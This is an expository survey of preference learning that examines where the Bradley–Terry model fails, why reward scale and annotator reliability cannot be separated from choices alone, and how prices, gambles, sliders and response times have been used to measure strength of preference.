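Choices can follow a consistent ranking and still not fit the Bradley–Terry model. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) lists increasingly strict conditions that choices can meet. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least 50% of the time, the moderate version at least 73%, and the strong version at least 88%. Bradley–Terry requires 95%, because the first two percentages correspond to distances of 1 and 2, which add to 3. A person who picks A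 over C 90% of the time meets all three transitivity conditions and ranks the options consistently, but no set of Bradley–Terry distances fits their choices.

Singh and Davidov (2026) report in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that researchers rarely verify the general form of additivity, which allows curves other than the logistic, and that real data often violate it. Their tests found substantial cycles and lack of fit that earlier analyses of the same kinds of data had missed. These tests apply to comparisons that produce a number, such as a winning margin, so they bear only indirectly on annotators who pick one of two chatbot responses.

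*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that Bradley–Terry scores exist exactly when each response can be assigned a positive number such that the odds of choosing one response over another equal the ratio of their numbers. When no such numbers exist, training still returns scores, but the training objective is best met by the Bradley–Terry model closest to the real choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

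The sizes of the learned rewards then depend on how often each pair is compared, even if people's preferences stay the same. Suppose A beats B and B beats C 73% of the time, but A beats C only 80% of the time instead of the 88% that a Bradley–Terry model would predict from the other two rates. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit puts A about 1.6 points above C. If the A–C pair is ten times as common as each of the others, the gap falls to 1.4, and if it is a tenth as common, the gap rises to 1.9.

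A dataset can also pass the test for reasons unrelated to how much anyone cares. Pukdee and colleagues show that the Bradley–Terry form holds when one process generates the preferred responses and another independently generates the rejected ones, as when a developer pairs a strong model's outputs with a weak one's. A response's score is the natural logarithm of how many times as often the strong model produces it as the weak one does. A response that the strong model produces three times as often as the weak one scores 1.1, whether or not a person would see any difference.

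The test also does little to identify the right curve. If the disturbances follow a normal distribution, two 73% steps should combine to 89%, and distinguishing that from the logistic curve's 88% takes thousands of answers about one pair. The test can at least rule out the linear curve used in some theoretical work, which predicts 96%.

### Large gaps are hard to measure

The formula is least reliable for large gaps, which matter most. Rates of 99% and 99.9% imply gaps that differ by 2.3 points, more than the entire gap implied by an 88% split, but the rates differ by only 9 choices in 1,000. If the true rate is 99.9%, a sample of 1,000 choices will contain no errors more than a third of the time. Any finite estimate of the gap then comes from a prior or from the reward model's smoothing rather than from the person's choices.

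In Whitfill and Slocum's example, avoiding a medical error is worth 100 units and each spelling improvement is worth 0.2. With $\beta=1$, people would pick the better-spelled answer 55% of the time, which is easy to measure, but they would pick the dangerous medical answer only about once in $10^{43}$ choices. In any realistic dataset, the choices would be unanimous whether the gap was 100 units or 15.

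Careless answers make the scale even less certain. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a correction that Paul Christiano and his co-authors used in 2017. It assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time and follow the Bradley–Terry model otherwise, so no response can win more than 95% of the time. If a response wins 94% of the time, the uncorrected formula gives a reward gap of 2.8 and the correction gives 4.5. Assuming 8% random answers instead gives 3.8. The assumed rate of carelessness thus has a large effect on the top of the scale, and people's choices on near-unanimous pairs provide little evidence of the actual rate.

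### Only the product of β and the reward enters the formula

More data would help with all of the problems so far, but not with the next one. The choice probabilities depend on $\beta$ and $r$ only through their product, so for any positive $k$,

$$\beta\,r=\frac{\beta}{k}\cdot k\,r$$

and the pairs $(r,\beta)$ and $(kr,\beta/k)$ fit every possible dataset equally well. A 73% split could come from a gap of 1 point and $\beta=1$, or from a gap of 10 points and $\beta=0.1$. An unreliable person with strong preferences looks like a reliable person with weak ones. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, describe the same ambiguity between players of a game: an erratic player with high stakes behaves exactly like a careful player with low stakes.

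A split of 73 to 27 rules out $10R_2$ for a person with $\beta=1$ but not for a person with $\beta=0.1$, so the split alone doesn't distinguish $R_2$ from $10R_2$. Each candidate is therefore a reward function paired with a level of reliability, $\beta$. One candidate could describe a careless user who cares deeply about tact, and another a careful user with a mild taste for bluntness. The candidates share a common scale only if the developer assumes the same $\beta$ for all of them.

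There is some reason to assume that all the candidate reward functions share the same $\beta$. They describe one person, with one set of habits, and it would be odd if learning what that person values also revealed how attentive they are. Still, the two could well be connected, for instance if people take more care over what matters to them, and no number of comparisons can rule this out. A scale based on a shared $\beta$ is therefore only as reliable as this assumption about people.

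### The direction of preference is an assumption too

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show how much depends on assumptions of this kind. They use "planner" to mean whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour, including every bias and limitation. An observer who knows the person's behaviour $\pi$ perfectly wants to split it into a planner $p$ and a reward function $R$ with $p(R)=\pi$. Their first theorem states that for every behaviour and every reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. The proof uses a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward function is.

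That planner looks like a cheat, and the natural reply is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs the pair. Three absurd pairs turn out to be about as simple as any pair can be:

- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that always takes the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else
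- a planner that always takes the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else

Any pair that fits must generate $\pi$, so no pair can be much simpler than $\pi$, and each of the pairs above adds only a few lines to a program for $\pi$. The pair that most people would recognise as correct has to specify far more. In one well-known experiment, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A full account of the planner would have to give the strength of that effect and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the correct pair is more complex than the others, but they do not prove it.

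Their result about the sign does not depend on that argument. For any planner $p$, define a reversed planner by $(-p)(R)=p(-R)$. Then

$$(-p)(-R)=p(R)=\pi$$

so a person who competently pursues $R$ behaves exactly like one who pursues the opposite of $R$ and gets everything backwards. Two minus signs add almost nothing to a program, and simplicity therefore cannot separate the two explanations.

The Bradley–Terry formula has the same symmetry, because $(-r,-\beta)$ gives the same product as $(r,\beta)$. Someone who picks the tactful answer 73% of the time might value tact with $\beta=1$, or dislike it equally with $\beta=-1$. Developers exclude the second reading by assuming that people usually pick what they value. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and argue that people must share some of them, because people often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes.

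Almost no one would reject the assumption that $\beta$ is positive, but it settles only the sign of the reward function, not its scale. To settle the scale, a developer must also assume how much noise there is in people's choices, and there is no obvious common-sense value for that. Armstrong and Mindermann set rescaling aside as unproblematic because it preserves the order of preferences, but preserving the order is enough only for an agent that maximises a single reward function.

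### Settling the scale by a constraint

Researchers have responded by estimating reliability along with the reward. Whether this helps depends on what breaks the tie between $(r,\beta)$ and $(kr,\beta/k)$.

Virk and colleagues do it for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player responds to the other with some noise, which they measure by a temperature $\tau$ (the inverse of $\beta$). The payoffs are a weighted sum of known features, with unknown weights $\theta$. The logarithms of the players' choice frequencies then give a set of linear equations,

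$$X\theta=\tau y$$

where $X$ and $y$ come from the features and the observed play. Doubling both $\theta$ and $\tau$ leaves the equations true. The method therefore estimates the ratio $\theta/\tau$ by least squares and then assumes that the vector $\theta$ has length 1.

In simulated games with ten actions per player, 10,000 observations and a true temperature $\tau$ of 2, the new method's average error in $\theta$ was 0.12. An existing method had an error of 0.14 when given the true $\tau$, but 0.50 when given $\tau=1$ and 1.04 when given $\tau=4$. Most of the last two errors come from the wrong scale. Halving $\tau$ halves the estimated weights, which leaves them 0.5 short of the true length of 1, and doubling $\tau$ makes them 1 too long. The new method does well because it receives the true length instead of the true $\tau$. When Virk and colleagues supplied wrong lengths, from a tenth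 to ten times the true one, the relative weights remained accurate, but the estimated $\tau$ was wrong by the same factor as the length.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, use a constraint of this kind to personalise language models. They start with several versions of a model, each trained on a different reward, and infer from a user's pairwise choices how to blend them. The log-odds of a choice are the weighted sum of the reward differences, divided by a temperature $\tau$. Requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1 removes the ambiguity of scale and sign, though it also means the model cannot represent a user who wants less of a reward. The temperature stays free because the reward differences are bounded, and setting $\tau=1$ would keep every choice probability between 27% and 73%.

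With 100 comparisons from each simulated user, the blended models beat an equal blend in 64% to 92% of decided contests, depending on the task. A blend needs only the relative weights, so this success is not evidence that the method has recovered how much users care. Shen and colleagues discard magnitudes at the start, when they divide the reward differences in each pair by the largest one. A pair that differs by 0.1 and 0.05 on two rewards becomes identical to one that differs by 10 and 5. This method also stipulates the scale, by making each user's weights sum to 1, so $\tau$ would absorb the difference in strength of feeling between a passionate user and a nearly indifferent one.

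### Separate reliability for each annotator

With several annotators, the data can show who is more reliable, provided they all share the same underlying scores. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*, give annotator $u$ a precision $\gamma_u$, which corresponds to $\beta$. If one annotator prefers A to B 73% of the time and another 88%, the second has twice the precision of the first. Xie and colleagues prove that estimating separate precisions gives more accurate scores than treating everyone alike when the precisions differ.

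The unit again comes from a constraint, and they suggest setting the average precision to 1. In the example, the precisions are then 2/3 and 4/3, and the gap between A and B is 1.5 points. If a third annotator joins who prefers A 95% of the time, the precisions become 1/2, 1 and 3/2, and the gap rises to 2 points. Adding a more careful annotator therefore makes the first two annotators' preferences appear a third stronger.

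The assumption that annotators share the same scores is reasonable for the tasks that Xie and colleagues have in mind, such as judging how hard a courier's route is, where there are correct answers and disagreement mostly reflects skill. It is much less reasonable for matters of taste, where an annotator who cares twice as much would look twice as precise. Xie and colleagues also keep only the ranking from their first stage, not the distances. They take the numbers from a separate predictive model and adjust them as little as possible to match the ranking. For example, if the model gives scores of 3, 7 and 5 to three items ranked in ascending order, the adjusted scores are 3, 6 and 6. So the method estimates relative reliability from people's choices and stipulates a unit for it, but takes its final scale from the predictive model.

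Liu and colleagues let reliability depend on an annotator's background. One of their motivating datasets contains feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries, who differ in expertise and attentiveness. They write reliability as a known baseline plus a learned correction, and allow reliability to be negative for people who tend to prefer the worse answer. The baseline must not be zero everywhere, or larger rewards would be indistinguishable from higher reliability in the data. The choice of baseline also sets the unit of reward, because doubling both the baseline and the correction while halving all rewards would leave every prediction unchanged.

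### Fitting β on a task with a known reward

Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that $\beta$ is not identifiable without a calibration reward, meaning a reward function that the researcher already knows. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) supply one by telling a person what to value, such as points assigned to the coloured cells of a grid. They then ask the person to give feedback as though these preferences were their own. Because the researchers know $r$, they can estimate $\beta$ from the person's mistakes and use it to infer an unknown reward.

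In their simulations they fitted $\beta$ on four calibration rewards with five queries each. When the simulated people were noisy, the fitted value gave much better reward estimates than the default of $\beta=1$ and did about as well as the true value. Guessing $\beta$ too high did more harm than guessing too low. A low guess only leaves the learner less certain, but a high guess can make it nearly rule out the true reward function after a single mistake. If a person picks the worse of two options whose true rewards differ by 1 point, the true reward function gives that choice a probability of 27% when the learner assumes $\beta=1$, but only 0.7% when it assumes $\beta=5$.

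Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting $\beta$ helped with short-sightedness and with a tendency to judge an experience by its most intense moment, but not with excessive optimism or pessimism about chance events. In that case, the best-fitting $\beta$ varied between reward functions, and a value from the calibration task did not carry over to the real task.

In a user study, seven people then each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five rewards. The controls for demonstrations were deliberately slippery. Fitting $\beta$ improved what the learner inferred from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, where people were close to perfect. The study is small, and its comparisons suggest another limit on fitting $\beta$, because people who hardly ever err in calibration provide very little information about it.

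This approach estimates $\beta$ rather than stipulating it, but the estimate is in units of the assigned reward. It applies to people's own values only if they are as reliable about those values as about points a researcher has given them. Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge that they assume they can get a person to adopt a given reward function, and that this may be difficult in other settings. A person may diligently pursue 2 assigned points without caring about them twice as much as 1, or at all.

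Money can also set the scale, without requiring anyone to pretend. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) attaches known payments to the options and estimates each person's $\beta$ from how their choices respond. Suppose someone picks A over B 73% of the time, but only 62% of the time when B comes with an extra $5. The log-odds of picking A fall from 1 to 0.5, so $\beta$ is 0.1 per dollar and A's original lead was worth $10. This assumes that each extra dollar adds the same amount of value. A person who made no mistakes would reveal the same $10 lead by switching to B as soon as the payment exceeded that amount. The scale therefore comes from the payment, and the noise only lets the researcher estimate it without finding the exact switching point.

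## The view that strength of preference must be measured

Whitfill and Slocum propose that developers ask people to name a payment that reflects how much better one response is than another. They argue that a record of which response won each comparison lacks information that no algorithm can restore, so the strength of a preference has to come from the people who hold it.

### What the winner of a comparison leaves open

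Their main theorem concerns a developer choosing one language model from a set of feasible ones. The developer's preferences over whole models satisfy the axioms of expected utility, so a model's value is the sum, over all prompts, of the expected reward of its responses. The data consist of pairs of responses to the same prompt, each with a label for the better one. They prove that no algorithm using only such data, however many labels it has, picks the most preferred model for every feasible set and every preference the developer might have.

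The proof needs only two models and two prompts. The table shows the first model's lead over the second, in points of reward, under two preferences a developer could have.

| Developer's preference | Lead on prompt 1 | Lead on prompt 2 | Total lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Q | +1 | −3 | −2 |

A developer with preference P should choose the first model, and a developer with preference Q should choose the second. But both would label the data identically, because both prefer the first model's response to prompt 1 and the second model's response to prompt 2. An algorithm that uses only the labels must therefore return the same model to both developers, which is the wrong model for one of them.

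Real training runs also trade some prompts off against others. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out comparisons through a run of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without fitting a separate reward model first. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27% of the comparisons ended higher than it began. The data gave the algorithm no information about whether the gains elsewhere outweighed these increases.

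The theorem assumes that every label records the true preference without error, so it doesn't contradict the result of Skalse and colleagues that noisy comparisons preserve the multiplier when $\beta$ is known. If people followed the Bradley–Terry model with $\beta=1$, their choices on prompt 1 would split 95–5 under P and 73–27 under Q, and an algorithm could tell the two developers apart. Whitfill and Slocum reject relying on this noise for empirical reasons that don't depend on the theorem. They argue that most datasets contain only one judgement of each pair, and that people would reject an obvious spelling mistake and a dangerous medical error almost equally often.

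The theorem also depends less on the ordinal form of the answers than its wording suggests. A single ordinal answer would distinguish P from Q if the developer said which of the two whole models they preferred, or which of two improvements they would rather have. The theorem rules out relying on comparisons within a prompt, but people can still reveal strength of preference through their choices if they are offered suitable options.

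### Asking for a price

Whitfill and Slocum instead asked labelers to put a dollar figure on their preferences. Labelers saw a prompt with two responses, ranked the responses, and entered their willingness to pay, which is the most they would be happy to pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. Whitfill and Slocum prefer money to a rating scale because \$5 is worth five times as much as \$1, but a rating of 5 is not necessarily five times as good as a rating of 1.

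They then fit the reward function to the prices by least squares:

$$\hat r=\arg\min_r\sum_i\big(r(x_i,y_i')-r(x_i,y_i)-w_i\big)^2$$

Here $w_i$ is the price of moving from response $y_i$ to response $y_i'$ on prompt $x_i$. If someone would pay \$3 for the improvement, the loss is smallest when the two scores differ by exactly 3, whereas no finite difference minimises the Bradley–Terry loss for a single label. Whitfill and Slocum prove that with accurate prices for every pair, maximising the fitted reward always selects the most preferred feasible model. The rewards for each prompt can still be shifted by a separate constant, which doesn't affect the choice of model, but a single multiplier now applies to all prompts.

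Five labelers, some undergraduates and others freelancers who had labeled chatbot responses before, priced more than 25,000 pairs. The pairs came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The labelers reported that giving prices took roughly 6–10% longer than only choosing. On a small set of pairs that several of them judged, their answers matched about 67% of the time.

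The prices look sensible in the two examples that Whitfill and Slocum print. In one, a labeler valued the improvement at 6.34 because the worse response to a question about data structures was just a spreadsheet error message. The improvement in the other was valued at 0.13, since both responses explained the term "nuclear family" adequately and one was only more formal and informative.

### What the prices improved

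The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeler to judge the models as wholes. Labelers chose and priced the responses to each prompt, and then said which model they preferred overall. One algorithm saw only the choices and the other saw the prices, and each had to decide how much weight to give each model in a blend. Across 401 cases, the algorithm with prices favoured the labeler's preferred model 90.27% of the time, against 83.29% for ordinary DPO. The two disagreed in 48 cases, where the algorithm with prices was right in 44 and DPO in 16. (Both count as right when the labeler had no preference.)

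This is good evidence that prices help to add up improvements across prompts. But the extra information often seems to make no difference, since the two algorithms agreed in 88% of cases. The estimate may be somewhat too high, because Whitfill and Slocum piloted several ways to arrange the labelling and expanded the one that had looked promising.

A second experiment replaced people with a reward model whose scores served as the true rewards. One version of a seven-billion-parameter language model learned from the exact differences in score, and another learned only from which response scored higher. The version trained on differences achieved about 50% more true reward, and did better after 2,000 training steps than the other did after 14,000. The experiment measured the benefit of error-free magnitudes but did not test whether people can supply them.

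The final experiment trained the same kind of model on the human data. The first five rows of the table give the share of held-out pairs on which the model ranked the better response higher.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Pairs weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Pairs weighted by importance, as rated by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
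| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The model trained on prices was no better overall at recognising the preferred response. It did better on pairs where more was at stake and much worse on style, which is the right trade-off according to the theory. The differences are small, and Whitfill and Slocum report no margins of error. They also vary with the KL coefficient $\lambda$, the weight on staying close to the original model. The advantage on price-weighted pairs was 28 percentage points at $\lambda=0.01$, 4 at $\lambda=0.1$ and 5 at $\lambda=0.25$. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two models scored within half a point of each other.

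Whitfill and Slocum also offer two pieces of evidence against the Bradley–Terry model, and neither is strong. Training on prices reduced the squared error in predicting held-out prices by 55.92% compared with training on choices. This shows that a model can learn a pattern in the prices, but a model trained on prices should predict them better than one that has never seen any. They also found that the prices had a more peaked distribution with thinner tails than the logistic curve, which they say the Bradley–Terry model implies. But the logistic curve in that model describes the noise in repeated judgements of one pair. It doesn't restrict how reward gaps vary between pairs, so a histogram of prices for different pairs doesn't test the model.

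### What a price measures

The labelers never had to pay the prices they named. Whitfill and Slocum reply that economists have found real and hypothetical payments to be broadly similar. If everyone exaggerated every price by the same factor, rescaling the prices would remove the error. Uneven exaggeration would be more harmful. A labeler might name a high price for medical accuracy because that seems responsible, while pricing style honestly, and the design could not detect this. The labelers were also pricing answers to other people's questions, and it isn't obvious what someone should pay for a better explanation of data structures that they never asked for.

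The method also assumes that each extra dollar adds the same value, which is reasonable for small sums but not for large ones. A person who would pay \$5 for a tidier answer but has only \$500 to spare cannot show that they value avoiding a fatal error more than a hundred times as much.

Even if the prices are accurate, the final rewards are not in dollars. The method divides each labeler's prices by their standard deviation, so a \$4 improvement for someone whose prices have a standard deviation of \$2 counts the same as a \$20 improvement for someone whose prices have a standard deviation of \$10. This preserves the ratios between one labeler's prices, but comparisons between labelers depend on a convention that gives everyone's prices equal spread. Only one labeler priced each training pair, so a labeler who happened to receive more serious questions would have their prices shrunk more.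 In part of the study, labelers did not use money and instead valued improvements relative to a reference improvement worth 1. A further rescaling gives all the prices the standard deviation of Bradley–Terry rewards, so that $\lambda$ has a similar effect in both methods.

Money provides a common unit for rival hypotheses about one person, which choices between answers do not. Suppose the assistant has credence 0.6 that its user values bluntness and would pay \$2 for the blunt answer, and credence 0.4 that the user values tact and would pay \$5 for the tactful one. The credence-weighted values are \$1.20 and \$2, so the assistant should be tactful. Multiplying the second reward function by 10 is no longer a harmless change of units, because it would now predict that the user would pay \$50.

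This works only if a dollar is worth the same to the user under both hypotheses. If the user who values tact also cares half as much about money, their \$5 is worth only as much as \$2.50 under the other hypothesis. The tactful answer's weighted value then falls to \$1, below the blunt answer's. Payments cannot show whether a dollar is worth the same under both hypotheses, because they measure only how much an answer is worth relative to money. The assumption is more plausible for two hypotheses about one person than for two different people.

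### Choices between gambles

Whitfill and Slocum suggest lotteries as another way to collect magnitudes, though they have not tried it. The usual procedure is the standard gamble, which applies Ramsey's and von Neumann and Morgenstern's method directly. Return to their example of a medical error worth 100 units to avoid and a spelling improvement worth 0.2. The developer can have the spelling fixed for certain, or take a gamble that fixes the medical answer with probability $p$ and otherwise changes nothing. The experimenter adjusts $p$ until the developer is indifferent, at which point

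$$u(\text{spelling})=p\cdot u(\text{medical})$$

Indifference at $p=1/500$ means that the medical fix is worth 500 times as much. The question doesn't involve money, so the answer doesn't depend on how the value of money changes as a person spends more. The question also doesn't require repeated choices to estimate an error rate.

The drawback is that people have to think clearly about small chances. Someone who cannot distinguish a 1 in 500 chance from a 1 in 1,000 chance when choosing leaves the ratio uncertain by a factor of two. An experimenter can reduce the problem by using an intermediate improvement, although any errors in the two answers multiply. For example, if someone is indifferent between the spelling fix and a 1 in 20 chance of the intermediate fix, and between the intermediate fix and a 1 in 25 chance of the medical one, the ratio is still 500.

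Preferences between gambles do not determine a reward function's multiplier, so a developer who wants to compare hypotheses still needs an outcome that has the same value under all of them. Money served this purpose in the example above.

### Sliders and graded answers

A slider is easier to use than a gamble. In the method of Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, a person watches two robot movements and places a slider between −1, a strong preference for one, and 1, a strong preference for the other. The model of the user assumes that the slider position is proportional to the reward gap until the gap reaches a saturation point, beyond which every gap gets a full 1 or −1:

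$$\psi=\frac{r(P)-r(Q)}{\alpha\,\delta}$$

Here $\delta$ is the largest reward gap between any two available movements for this person, and $\alpha$ is the fraction of that gap at which the slider saturates. With $\alpha=0.5$, a slider position of 0.4 means the rewards of the two movements being compared differ by a fifth of $\delta$. An ordinary choice between them would show only which one has the higher reward.

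In simulated driving with 20 queries per user, Wilde and colleagues found that sliders improved the match between the learned and true reward weights from 0.77 to 0.86, where 1 means the weights point in the same direction. In two user studies, with 18 and 14 people, participants taught a robot to serve a drink. Rewards learned from sliders predicted people's further slider answers better than rewards learned from a choice of "A", "B" or "about equal". But people did not rate the resulting robot behaviour significantly higher, and they found choosing slightly easier than using the slider. Their slider answers were also noisy, and the researchers assumed a standard deviation of 0.35 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with 0.1 in the simulations.

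The slider measures each preference relative to the person's own largest reward gap, $\delta$. If all of a person's rewards are multiplied by ten, so is $\delta$, and the slider position stays the same. Two people with the same relative priorities therefore can't be told apart by their slider positions, even if one cares intensely about how the robot serves the drink and the other barely cares.

A label between 0 and 1 can easily be mistaken for a measure of strength of preference. In an earlier method, *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Wong and Lin, 2020) let people give any value in that range and trained the reward model to match it as a choice probability. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label of 0.87 therefore implies a reward gap of 1.9 points. However, the paper's simulated labels depended on how good the winning movement was relative to the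 10th and 90th percentiles of all rewards, not on how far it beat the loser. A winner with a reward of 80 got the same label against an opponent with 79 as against one with 10. Simulated robots trained on these labels still earned more reward than robots trained on plain choices.

Coarser answers are easier for people to give. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) notes that people find it hard to report numerical values, whereas many datasets already label preferences as "strong" or "weak". It treats a preference as strong when the gap exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Each label then bounds the gap, but only in units of $\tau$, and people may differ on how large a gap counts as strong.

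The concern about difficulty is old. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) observed that people can compare items more easily or quickly than score them, and asked how much less noisy comparisons must be to give better estimates. The answer depends on the task, but the question applies to every instrument here. A price that takes 10% longer to give can be well worth the time, unless prices are so noisy that spending the extra time on ten more choices would have been more useful than collecting a hundred prices.

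### Which pair is easier to compare?

People can also reveal strength of preference without giving a number. *Comparing Comparisons*, a 2024 workshop paper, shows a person two pairs of robot movements, asks which pair is easier to compare, and then asks for a preference within that pair. It treats the easier pair as the one with the larger reward gap. If a person ranks A above B and B above C, and finds A and B exactly as easy to compare as B and C, then B's reward lies halfway between those of A and C. Enough such answers can determine all the ratios between gaps.

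*Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) supplies a theory for this by defining a psychometric utility as a function whose differences represent the intensity of preferences and whose absolute differences represent ease of comparison. Such a function is cardinal, so only its zero point and multiplier remain open. As with gambles, the multiplier between two hypotheses has to come from another source.

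But comparisons can be easy for reasons other than a large gap. *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024) proposes that ease depends on the difference in value between the options divided by their dissimilarity across features. Options are easiest to compare when one is at least as good as the other in every respect. Consider two answers that are identical except that one contains a spelling mistake worth 0.2 points. If dissimilarity is the sum of the differences across features, the ratio is 0.2 to 0.2, or 1. If one medical answer is 10 points better than another on accuracy but 4 points worse on clarity, the ratio is 6 to 14, or about 0.43. A person would find the spelling pair easier to compare, even though the difference in value is thirty times as large in the medical pair. Whitfill and Slocum's objection to choice frequencies therefore also applies to judgements of ease.

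### Inferring strength from response times

People often decide quickly when one option is much better and slowly when the two are close. An interface can easily record how long each decision takes, and several recent methods use this time to measure strength of preference without asking people for anything extra.

Most of these methods rely on the drift-diffusion model from psychology. A person comparing A with B accumulates evidence, starting from zero. The evidence drifts towards A at a rate equal to the reward difference $v=r(A)-r(B)$, while random noise pushes it up and down:

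$$S(t)=v\,t+B(t)$$

Here $B(t)$ is standard Brownian motion, a random walk in continuous time. The person chooses A if the evidence reaches an upper boundary $a$ first, and B if it reaches $-a$ first. The moment of contact is the decision time $T$. The model gives

$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}},\qquad \mathbb{E}[T]=\frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry model with $\beta=2a$, so people who wait for more evidence before deciding also choose more reliably.

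The noise averages out to zero, which means that the average endpoint equals the drift rate multiplied by the average time. Rearranging gives the reward difference:

$$v=\frac{\mathbb{E}[S(T)]}{\mathbb{E}[T]}$$

This is like calculating a speed from a distance and a time. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) puts the boundaries at $\pm\tfrac12$, which corresponds to $\beta=1$. The table gives the model's predictions for those boundaries, with time in the model's units. The last two columns give the number of answers about one pair needed to estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.1.

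| Reward difference | How often people pick A | Mean endpoint | Mean time | Answers needed, choices only | Answers needed, with times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.231 | 0.231 | 510 | 430 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.381 | 0.190 | 950 | 530 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.493 | 0.099 | 15,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.500 | 0.050 | 2.2 million | 2,000 |

Reward differences of 5 and 10 produce almost the same choices, but the decision time halves. Times add a great deal of information when differences are large and choices are nearly unanimous, but little when differences are small. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, prove the general result for rewards that are weighted sums of known features: with choices alone, the estimation error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, whereas with times the variance grows only linearly. Their experiments,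 including on about 500,000 generated images, confirm the advantage. But they simulated both the choices and the times from the drift-diffusion model, so the results show what times could contribute if the model were true.

### Separating strength from caution

Response times can also separate the reward from $\beta$, which choices alone cannot do. In the drift-diffusion model, a person with a gap of 10 points and $\beta=0.1$ makes the same choices as one with a gap of 1 point and $\beta=1$, but decides a hundred times as fast. This is because the evidence moves ten times as fast towards a boundary that is a tenth as far away.

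To use this, the developer has to estimate the boundary. Sawarni and colleagues show that their method still recovers the reward divided by $a$ when the boundary is unknown, which is enough to maximise a single reward function. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, estimate the boundary from the fastest answers. The drift has little time to act in a very quick decision, so the frequency of such decisions depends mostly on how far away the boundary is.

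Their method then converts each answer and its response time into an estimate of the reward difference and averages these estimates. This works even if each annotator answers only once. Suppose half the annotators prefer A by 10 points and the other half prefer B by 1 point, all with boundaries at $\pm\tfrac12$. A wins about 63% of the choices, so the Bradley–Terry model infers a gap of 0.55 in A's favour, but the true average gap is 4.5. Response times reveal the larger gap because A's supporters answer much faster.

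One ambiguity remains even with perfect data. The model sets the strength of the noise in the evidence to 1. If the reward difference, the boundary and the noise were all ten times as large, the evidence would follow the same path on a larger scale and reach the boundary at the same moment, so the choices and response times would be identical. Using response times therefore replaces the assumption that a person is equally reliable under every candidate reward function with the assumption that their evidence is equally noisy under each one. This is an improvement, because caution plausibly varies with the situation, but $R_2$ and $10R_2$ can be distinguished only if we accept the new assumption.

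### Response times from real people

Echenique and colleagues tested their method on 13,793 decisions by 98 people who chose between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. They compared the estimated weights on money and delay with the average of weights fitted to each person separately. With 5,000 answers, the cosine similarity (where 1 means the weights point in the same direction) was about 0.998 with response times and 0.993–0.994 without them, or angles of roughly 4 and 6.5 degrees. The test supports the claim about relative weights but does not check the overall magnitude, because cosine similarity ignores the length of the weight vector and the target itself came from choices alone.

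Sun and colleagues trained a model to infer a new person's reward function from a few examples of their choices. They tested it on 42 people choosing between options that each gave them one of two foods at random. With 16 examples from each group of people not seen in training, the model predicted 70.5% of choices correctly when it had response times and 63.1% when it did not. In simulations with a small language model, response times raised accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of people from 69.4% to 87.5% but lowered it slightly on familiar ones, from 92.5% to 90.5%. Sun and colleagues also prove that, without response times, a simplified model that computes its answer from the examples with a fixed linear map must fail for some people. The proof does not show that choices lack the information, since under the Bradley–Terry model their frequencies would reveal the same rewards.

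Both of these datasets involve short, simple decisions. A person who compares two long chatbot answers spends much of the time reading, which the drift-diffusion model has to treat as a delay before the decision begins. Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often assume this delay is constant for images, but that it may depend on the text in language tasks. An unnoticed delay hides large differences more than small ones. For example, a delay of 0.05 units would double the average time for a gap of 10 and make it look like a gap of 5, while a gap of 1 would still look like 0.8.

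Differences in caution cause a similar error. If one annotator sets boundaries twice as far apart as another, a developer who assumes the boundaries are equal will infer that the more cautious annotator cares about half as much. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that caution may vary across annotators and over time, although their main results assume a common boundary. Response times also depend on how hard a flaw is to detect. A labeler can reject a misspelled answer at a glance but may need several minutes to discover that a recommended dose is dangerous, so response times alone would make the spelling mistake seem more important.

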